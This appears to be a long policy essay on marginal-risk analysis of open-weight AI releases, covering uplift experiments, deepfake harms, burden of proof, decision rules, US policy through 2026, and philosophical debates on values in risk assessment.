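The choice of attacker matters because a model helps different attackers in different ways. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack the skills for the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and put the same information to use. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

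For example, a model might raise a lone novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and an expert group's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance quadruples, but the group's rises by more percentage points (5, compared with 0.3). If 100 novices and one group each attempt an attack, the model adds an average of 0.3 successful attacks by novices and 0.05 by the group. If only ten novices try, it adds 0.03 by novices, and the group becomes the bigger concern. An experiment with volunteers can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

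The choice of task can matter even more. The 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant uplift, but they tested only planning and searching for information. RAND used 15 teams, and OpenAI used 50 experts and 50 students, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

Two later experiments used much stronger models and produced very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only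 the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, but the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the experiment, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

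Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. The written-test results, however, come from only ten people.

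Both experiments included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the models probably don't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. A developer will therefore report a large uplift if it uses the written tests as a stand-in for an attack, and little or none if it uses the laboratory tasks. Even the laboratory tasks cover only part of an attack, since Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

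Both experiments compared AI with the internet, not open-weight models with closed ones, so neither measured what publishing a model's weights adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes that effect as still unclear.

Reflection AI compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3, by giving 20 people with no scientific or technical education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten people used each model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

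The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The experiment can't establish this because no participants worked without AI. The many zeros do suggest that neither model quickly turns a novice into an expert, but they aren't evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

Developers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests on a biology test, the second-highest rate among 13 models, but that figure describes the model as released, before anyone retrains it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced team could get out of it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The released version is still the right one for studying accidents among ordinary users, but the worst case is a better guide to deliberate misuse because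 modified copies circulate.

The comparison also depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the safeguards. If the safeguards are that easy to get around, publishing weights adds less risk than it would if they worked perfectly. But the absolute risk is then higher than people would expect given the safeguards.

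### Who bears the harm

A total of expected harm does not show who suffers it. Sexual images made without consent, which the original framework identified as a considerable marginal risk, harm particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants built to depict identifiable individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

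These figures show how uneven the harm is, but they do not count victims. One download can produce any number of images or none, and not every variant is for sexual images, although many creators signalled that purpose. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) says that this kind of abuse also disproportionately harms LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities.

A net total doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose a release gives a million people a benefit worth $20 each and costs 1,000 other people $10,000 each. The benefits come to $20 million and the harm to $10 million, a net gain of $10 million. The total would be the same if the harm were spread across the million beneficiaries at $10 each, and most of them would accept that loss in exchange for $20. But the 1,000 get nothing in return, and victims of anonymous abuse can rarely find anyone to compensate them. If a regulator gives the losses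 of these 1,000 people three times the weight, the net gain becomes a net loss of $10 million.

No experiment can show whether the right weight is one or three. Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think nobody should have to endure sexual abuse so that others can have a useful tool.

The same group can also be harmed repeatedly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that video models were following the pattern of image models in 2022, when most victims were women and girls. A few open-weight models dominate the communities that make sexual videos with AI. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual-content video models on the sharing site Civitai and an archive of it. This is indirect evidence about abuse, because the paper used sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent.

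Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers can reduce the harm by filtering sexual material out of the training data and adding safeguards before release. If they are right, a developer can keep most of a model's benefits while better protecting the people most at risk. Comparing the planned release only with no release would leave out that option.

### Who gets the benefits

Benefits are also spread unevenly. Tse and colleagues argue that open release lets communities in developing regions study and adapt leading models. A total in dollars may undervalue this, because a clinic in a poor country that saves $1,000 may be able to do more for its patients than a rich hospital that saves $10,000. Counting every dollar equally can also understate the harm to victims of abuse.

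People who are allowed to download a model may not be able to use it. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced attackers to pose most of the misuse risk from these models. A school in a poor country faces the same obstacle unless another company hosts the model. An analyst who counts everyone as a potential beneficiary but only well-funded attackers as a threat is considering this obstacle when estimating harms but not when estimating benefits.

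Security teams can inspect open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so they depend less on a few providers. A large bank has the staff to do this, but a small clinic may not, even though it faces some of the same attackers. If a release helps both attackers and defenders, the bank may end up safer and the clinic less safe, which an average improvement in security would hide.

### Putting power and attacks on one scale

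Less concentrated power is probably the hardest benefit to compare with the risk of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who download open weights can set different rules. Who sets these rules matters more as people rely more on AI to find information and communicate. Open weights can also increase competition among companies that build products on AI models, but they are unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing power much less concentrated.

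Analysts can at least try to estimate the probability of an attack and count its victims. Concentrated power is harder to quantify because it is a lasting condition that comes in degrees, and there is no agreed way to measure how much one release changes it. People also object to concentrated power for different reasons. Some fear that those who hold it will abuse it, which can be expressed as a probability of harm. Others think people should have a say in the systems that shape their lives even if a single company would run them well, and this objection can't be expressed that way.

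Comparing the two risks still requires a judgment about how bad one harm is relative to the other. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1.0% to 1.2%, which adds an average of 20 deaths a year. Suppose it also lowers the yearly chance that a small group takes lasting control of a country from 2.0% to 1.9%. The release is then worthwhile only to someone who thinks such a takeover is at least as bad as 20,000 deaths, because 0.1% of 20,000 is 20. People will disagree about that, and nobody can measure the 0.1 percentage-point reduction. The release might not lower the chance of a takeover at all, since a group seeking control could also use the weights.

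*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of weight releases instead of an ideological commitment to openness. This is a fair answer to the view that developers should always publish weights, but the analysis would still have to put some value on spreading power, because leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. The paper also calls it irresponsible to release weights in the most extreme case, where they can create weapons of mass destruction.

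### When a narrow comparison can be neutral

Defenders of marginal-risk analysis can reply that it wasn't designed to answer questions about fairness and power. A marginal-risk estimate can be neutral on these if it is only one input to the decision and someone openly weighs the rest. Similarly, a blood test isn't biased just because it leaves out the patient's wishes, as long as the doctor asks about them before choosing a treatment.

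The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus for evaluating the risks of openness in marginal terms. People who agree to measure each risk this way can still disagree about how to add the risks up and what benefits would justify them.

Whether an assessment is neutral depends on how people conduct and use it. Analysts have to list the harms and benefits they did not estimate, so that readers don't assume these are zero. They also have to use the same baseline for benefits as for risks, and show which groups gain and which lose. Somebody with the authority to stop the release then has to weigh the harms against the benefits before the model weights are public, and publish the reasons for the decision. If the decision rests on the risk estimate alone, whatever the estimate left out also affects the outcome.

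Tse and colleagues meet some of these conditions. They ask developers to weigh the added risk of an open release against its added benefit, and they expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. This openly acknowledges that the weighing depends on values, but it leaves the weighing to a company that may profit from the release and gives no say to the women in the deepfakes.

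Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in all four of its risk categories, which means the model does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open-weight models. If a company treats such a rating as sufficient for release, it does not have to ask whether the risk from those other models was acceptable or who was already bearing it.

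## Who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that research could not yet establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. How a government should respond depends on the burden of proof, which determines who has to supply the evidence and what happens if nobody can. The finding supports leaving developers alone if they may publish weights until somebody shows a danger, but it supports restriction if they may not publish until somebody shows that the release is safe.

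The laboratory experiment by Hong and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows how much the burden of proof can matter. By their estimate, AI might have made novices anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Because this range includes 1, which means no effect, the experiment does not prove that AI helps novices. It also does not prove that AI falls short of doubling their success, because the range extends above 2. If a study of open weights had equally uncertain results, a regulator would have to decide against whichever side had to prove its case.

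### Two defaults

Kapoor and colleagues placed the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They wrote that policymakers could consider further intervention if research reduced the uncertainty about a kind of misuse and showed that its marginal risk was significant. They also wanted sufficient justification for any rule that would be costly for open developers to follow. Their examples included proposals on liability and watermarking, which these developers would struggle to comply with because they can't monitor what people do with their models.

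In the same recommendations, Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented, and they asked competition regulators to measure it. Yet they counted missing evidence of harm against restrictions without counting missing evidence of benefit against release. This difference in treatment may be justified, but it comes from a presumption in favor of release rather than from the research.

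One of the paper's co-authors soon used the finding to argue for openness. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, he presented it as a balance to the case against open models and hoped for a debate grounded in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". This is good advice about models that people can already test, but it makes the burden of proof nearly impossible to meet for future models, because nobody can show what a model does before it exists. Some companies set an even higher standard, as Meta did with its "uniquely enable" test.

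Under the opposite default, a developer has to show that a release is acceptably safe before making it. American law uses this default for drugs and the other for dietary supplements. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Supplements usually need no approval, and under a 1994 law the government has to prove that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes.

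One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they are best placed to find the evidence. Before release, they hold the weights and decide whether outsiders can test the model. If publication is allowed by default, a developer that runs no tests will find no danger and can go ahead. Requiring the developer to make a case for safety gives it a reason to run tests, but also a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to find danger, so a regulator would need independent testers to check the results.

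The main objection is that nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone do harm. A law requiring such proof would in effect ban open weights. Even an achievable standard could favour big companies, because a university might be unable to run tests that take OpenAI a few weeks. The default therefore works only with a stated standard, such as showing that the model stays below a fixed level of capability even after a skilled team has retrained it for misuse. OpenAI voluntarily did something close to this for gpt-oss. A regulator could require this test only for the most capable models and leave developers of other models free to publish.

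### What the US government decided in 2024

The main official report to use the marginal-risk method is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden's executive order requested. NTIA based the report largely on 332 public comments, two public events and further meetings with experts. "Dual-use foundation models" have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health.

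NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from smaller AI models, and from other technologies such as search engines. For decisions about restricting weights, the risk also had to go beyond that from weights already in circulation. The test therefore combines several of the baselines described earlier and counts only the risk beyond all of them. NTIA added that this did not make it wise to publish an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones existed.

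NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did, though future models might. It considered the marginal risk of hacking unclear, and thought that help with phishing and other deception might be the largest near-term effect. It discussed sexual images made without consent, but the models people used to make them were mostly too small to fall within its definition.

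NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Its recommendation still had to favour one side, because a government either restricts weights or doesn't. NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being and in favour of monitoring.

NTIA defended this default on the grounds that restrictions would burden research and business, and that banning releases would also cut off evidence about what open models do. It therefore wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted access, and said the government should consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially" outweighed marginal benefits. If a release has an expected harm of 6 and an expected benefit of 5 on a common scale, a regulator who simply compares the two would stop it, but one who follows NTIA's advice and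 requires a substantial difference probably would not.

NTIA also recognised a weakness in its own approach, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already public. The evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when a restriction would do little.

Its solution was for the government to look for warning signs earlier by testing the best closed models and treating their abilities as a forecast of what open-weight models would soon be able to do. The government would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and in open ones. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and prepare possible responses.

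An appendix illustrates this with a grid for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. One axis is the education a person would need to build the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to no special training. The other is the source of the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to local shops. If the person needs a doctorate and the materials come from a lightly regulated supplier, the government does nothing. If a master's degree is enough and the supplier faces no legal restrictions, the government considers restricting the models or the materials.

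NTIA offered the grid only as an example, but it is useful because it sets in advance what evidence would change the policy. Experts could test which square a model belongs in, but testing could not show that it is unacceptable for a hobbyist to have a weapon and tolerable for a person with a doctorate, since that depends on how many such people there are and how much risk the public should bear. The indicators measure what people can do with a model rather than what open release adds, so the monitoring plan relies less on marginal risk than the rest of the report.

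Open-weight models have turned out to gain new abilities soon after closed ones do. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a web version of part of its report, collects estimates of the lag from public comments. One group estimated about a year and a half, a company estimated six months to a year, and Meta answered that no general estimate was possible. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. NTIA's report came out nine months after the order that requested it. If the government took that long to turn a warning into a rule, the rule would arrive two to five months after the ability had reached open-weight models.

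### US policy by late 2026

The default that NTIA recommended at the Biden administration's request remains in place under President Trump. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but that July his administration published an AI plan that encouraged open-weight models. As of late 2026, no general federal rule requires a developer to show that a model is safe before publishing its weights.

The US government now reviews some advanced models before release, but apparently not open ones. An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the framework covers closed American models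 with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might come under review later if their abilities jump.

The size of the jump needed is not public. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns. NTIA had wanted indicators with thresholds. If the framework sets any thresholds for open-weight models, outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed them.

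The government's toughest known action against particular models also concerned closed ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July.

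The government thus demanded more evidence for closed models, which a company can switch off, than for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If irreversibility were the main concern, one would expect the opposite. One defence is that closed models are more capable and reach dangerous abilities first, so scarce testers should start with them. NTIA said much the same about using closed models as an early warning. But a warning only helps if somebody can act on it before an open model with similar abilities is released. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American officials can't require a developer to wait.

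US policy towards Chinese open-weight models has focused on who uses them and what developers need to build them. The government has not imposed a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The rule makes future Chinese models harder to train but does not affect weights already released.

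Some members of Congress think the government is again waiting too long for proof. A joint report led by the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The report also describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

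The comparison is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but the chairs picked cases in which the warning was right, and a default also has to handle warnings that turn out to be wrong. The House Homeland Security Committee does not want developers in general to have to prove that open weights are safe. Its recommendations begin with building an American alternative, and the heavier burden would fall on models from one country, for reasons that include espionage and dependence as well as misuse.

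If Congress did require licences for publishing weights, courts might put the burden of proof back on the government. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even if they don't. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor has the burden of proving that a film is unprotected and must go to court promptly. A similar rule for weights would still allow restrictions, but officials would have to justify each one.

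### How sure is sure enough

A simple rule from decision theory shows how strong the evidence should be. Let *p* be the probability that publishing the weights leads to some serious harm that a restriction would have prevented. Let *H* be the size of that harm and *B* the benefit that people lose if the government restricts the weights. A restriction avoids an expected harm of *p* × *H* and costs *B*, so the government should restrict if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, or

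p > B ÷ H

Suppose the probability is 10% and the benefit is 5. If the harm is 100, the threshold is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, which is below the probability, so the rule favours restriction. If the harm is 20, the threshold is 25% and the rule favours release. Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence, including the 10%, and still reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

They may disagree about values, for instance because one gives more weight to deaths. They may also disagree about a fact, because *H* is only the harm that the restriction would *avoid*. Suppose both think an attack would do 100 units of harm, but one believes that attackers denied these weights would do four fifths of it with other models. That person will think the restriction avoids only 20 units. The argument from availability, discussed earlier, thus affects the decision by lowering the estimate of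 *H*. Evidence about attackers could help settle this factual disagreement, but not a disagreement about how much weight to give deaths.

The rule also implies a ratio of harm to benefit for any standard of proof. Restricting a model only if harm is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the harm is twice the benefit. Requiring 95% certainty implies that the harm is barely larger than the benefit. Few people who worry about pandemics would accept either ratio. Requiring a developer to bring the probability of harm below 0.1% implies that the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, so this standard is far too strict for most fraud.

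"No evidence of increased risk" can also mean different things, depending on whether anyone ran a test and how likely that test was to detect a danger. Suppose the probability of serious harm is 10% before testing, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the danger 90% of the time and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.1%. If it would detect the danger only 36% of the time, which was the laboratory experiment's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the probability falls only to about 6.6%. If the probability must be below 5% for the model to pass, it passes in the first case and fails in the second, although researchers could truthfully report no significant increase in both. If nobody has run a test, the probability is still 10%.

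The rule always gives an answer once someone supplies the three numbers, so a burden of proof is needed only because nobody can supply them with confidence. NTIA wrote that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even for someone who could perfectly predict a model's performance. Officials who can't defend any particular value of *p* fall back on a default, but they can at least use the rule to choose one. A single default for both pandemics and phishing is hard to justify, because the right default depends on how the possible harm compares with the benefit. Where the harm is hundreds of times the benefit, even a small chance of it justifies a restriction, so it makes sense to require the developer to show safety. Where the two are of similar size, there is a much stronger case for requiring critics to prove the danger.

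### The value of waiting

The rule compares publishing now with never publishing. A developer can also wait, and this option is worth something because publishing can't be undone.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that comparing only the average benefits of two environmental decisions makes an irreversible one look better than it is, because the comparison leaves out the chance to act on what people learn in the meantime. A developer who leaves a valley wild can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore the valley if they discover after building that it was more valuable wild. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

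Suppose a model has a benefit of 5 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 40. The expected harm is 4, so publishing now is worth 1 on average, and under the simple rule the developer should release the model. Now suppose the developer can wait a year, which reduces the benefit by 0.5, and will then know for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, which has a 90% chance, the developer publishes it and people gain 4.5. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps it closed, and there is no benefit or harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05, on average, about four times as much as publishing now.

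This result depends entirely on learning something during the year and doesn't require an unusual fear of risk. If the year brings no new information, publishing at the end of it is worth 4.5 − 4, or 0.5, which is worse than publishing at once. Waiting is worthwhile in this example only if the year has at least a 14% chance of bringing a definite answer. A developer who is halfway through a good test should therefore usually finish it before publishing. The case for delay is much weaker when an official wants to wait "until we know more" but doesn't say how anyone would find out.

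The same calculation can also support the case for publishing. If the possible harm is 100, publishing now is worth −5, so the simple rule would restrict the model. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is safe to publish, waiting is again worth 4.05, because there is a 90% chance that it could then be published safely. Delaying the decision is therefore better than restricting the model permanently.

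In these examples, the information becomes available whether or not the developer publishes the weights. NTIA argued against restrictions because much of the information would not become available without publication, since researchers learn about open models by using them. That weakens the case for waiting, but less than it first appears, because developers can learn a good deal from a staged release like the one Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. They can't learn from it how criminals will use the weights once nobody is monitoring their use.

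Defenders of open weights also reply that delay can be irreversible. A hospital that would have used the model to find a security flaw may suffer an attack in the meantime, and publishing later won't undo it. If a few companies control the best models for long enough, they may gain a hold on the market, or on politics, that later releases can't break. NTIA warned that restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad, and these might not return. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid ceding the field to China. If businesses build on Chinese models while American developers wait, they may be reluctant to switch back.

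Irreversibility doesn't automatically favour keeping weights closed, because either choice can rule out later options, and those losses have to be compared. Over short periods, though, release is harder to reverse. A developer can end a delay in an afternoon, and three months is rarely enough for a monopoly to form, but released weights are permanently public from the first day. The harms of concentrated control build up over years, so they are a much stronger objection to an indefinite ban than to a short delay with a specific test at the end. Waiting is also much less valuable if an equivalent model is already public, because holding back this one keeps few options open.

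### Whether the analyst can stay out of it

In the decision rule, the analyst supplies the 10% and someone else supplies the 5 and the 100. If analysts could always work this way, a marginal-risk report would be neutral and all the value judgments would come afterwards. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that value judgments are part of a scientist's job because accepting hypotheses requires them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

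Many marginal-risk reports contain statements of the kind Rudner described. When a company concludes that a release adds only a "small" risk, or gives novices no "material" uplift, it has accepted a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. "Insufficient evidence" is also a conclusion of this kind, because evidence can only be insufficient for some purpose. The evidence Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 may have been enough to justify paying for better tests but not to justify banning open weights.

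Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. The scientist can serve both by reporting the probability that the batch is safe, but not by declaring it "safe" or "unsafe".

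A marginal-risk report in Jeffrey's style would give probabilities instead of using words like "small". For example, it might give a 70% probability that publishing the weights adds nothing to the yearly chance of an attack, 20% that it adds up to 0.2 percentage points, and 10% that it adds more. A hospital that rates the harm at 100 and a software company that rates it at 20 could both use these figures, and each could see why the other disagreed. This would improve on most current reports because the company that writes the report would no longer set the standard of proof for its readers.

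Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so the problem returns. This objection is not very convincing, since analysts can also state how unsure they are of the 10%. But they still have to decide when to stop testing and publish a number, and it would be strange to spend as long testing whether a model could help someone write phishing emails as testing whether it could help someone start a pandemic.

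Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion, and that each choice can lead to errors that affect other people. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, and not counting them could leave people exposed to dioxin. The final estimate of the probability that dioxin causes cancer depends on how the pathologists classified those slides.

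The same thing happens when experts grade a model's help with an attack. Suppose they review 100 simulated attempts and find that 4 would clearly have succeeded and another 8 might have. A strict grader reports 4% and a lenient one 12%. If the threshold is 5%, whether the model passes depends on the grader.

Jeffrey's approach can deal with part of this. The graders could report both figures, or estimate the chance that each borderline attempt would have worked. If that chance is a half, the combined estimate is 8%. They can try to make this estimate accurate without asking what it will be used for. But a real assessment involves many such choices, including how long to retrain the model, which attackers to imitate and which results to discard as faulty. Nobody can report the outcome for every combination, so some choices affect the figures without appearing in the report.

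In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that analysts may use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. An analyst may demand more tests because a missed pandemic risk would be terrible, but she may not report a high risk because she dislikes the company, or a low one because she favours open software. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether she has kept to this distinction, but publishing the grading rules before the tests begin and the raw results afterwards would make violations easier to spot.

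Assigning probabilities also doesn't determine which question the analyst should answer. An estimate of marginal risk applies to only one baseline, however precise it is. An analyst could report estimates for several baselines side by side and show separately who would bear the harm. Jeffrey's answer therefore works well for the final step, from estimate to verdict, and fairly well for borderline data if the analyst reports them openly. But choosing a baseline and deciding which harms to count still require value judgments.

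His answer also assumes that the scientist and the decision-maker are different people. For gpt-oss, OpenAI both assessed the marginal risk and decided to publish the weights. If a developer estimates the probability, weighs it against the benefits and has a commercial stake in the decision, replacing the word "small" with a percentage will not make the assessment independent. An outside body could take over either the testing or the decision, which would give readers a better idea of whose values determined the result.

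## Whether the shared method settled the dispute

Better tests can show a model's abilities, but people may still disagree about whether its developer should have published the weights. By 2026 governments, companies and critics were testing the same open-weight models and reading one another's results, so it is possible to check how much agreement this produced.

### When figures settle a disagreement

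Shared figures settle a dispute if the parties come to agree once they have them. The parties may instead accept the figures and still disagree about the baseline, how much total risk to tolerate, who is responsible, which harms and benefits count, or who has to prove what, in which case the dispute has only shifted to those questions.

As an invented example, suppose a critic expects a release to raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 2 percentage points, and a supporter expects 0.2. A good study then finds 0.4, and both believe it. If each would accept an increase of up to 1 point, they now agree that the developer may publish, and the study has settled the dispute. If the critic would accept at most 0.3 points and the supporter still accepts 1, they agree on the chance of an attack but disagree about whether the developer may publish. The critic's lower limit was part of the dispute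 from the start, but nobody noticed it while the two estimates were so far apart.

People can also keep a conclusion by finding a new reason for it whenever evidence undermines an old one. This is hard to tell from a dispute that has honestly moved to a different question, since in both cases the parties keep their opinions after seeing new figures. One useful sign is whether they said beforehand what result would change their minds.

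### What narrowed after 2024

Views have converged most clearly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The estimates NTIA collected in 2024 ranged from six months to a year and a half and came from people with a stake in the answer. In the summer of 2026, two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, a model Z.AI had published in June.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models released four months before it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten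 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Both teams could have missed the same thing, but their test results are much better evidence than the guesses of 2024.

AISI considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and these lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face. AISI also did not tune the open-weight models for the tasks, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in ability it saw in April in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

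Evidence also weakened one argument for worrying less about open weights. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that critics wrongly assumed anyone who downloads a model can match its real-world effectiveness without the necessary computing power and tools. The tools still matter, but the computing has become cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, which a host can monitor. Setting up private hardware would cost an attacker more.

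People now disagree less on each of these points than they did in 2024. But the lag measures ability, so even someone who knows it exactly doesn't know how much harm a release will add.

### GLM-5.3, from August to October

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, made this partial agreement harder to sustain. When Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026, the company said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks of further testing and work on safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.AI had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

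Baptista and Chen quoted a researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing open weights. Z.AI also said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, a rule it could enforce only on its own service.

Two weeks lengthens the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured by only roughly 7% to 12%. The extra time may still have been worthwhile if Z.AI's security partners learned something from their early access.

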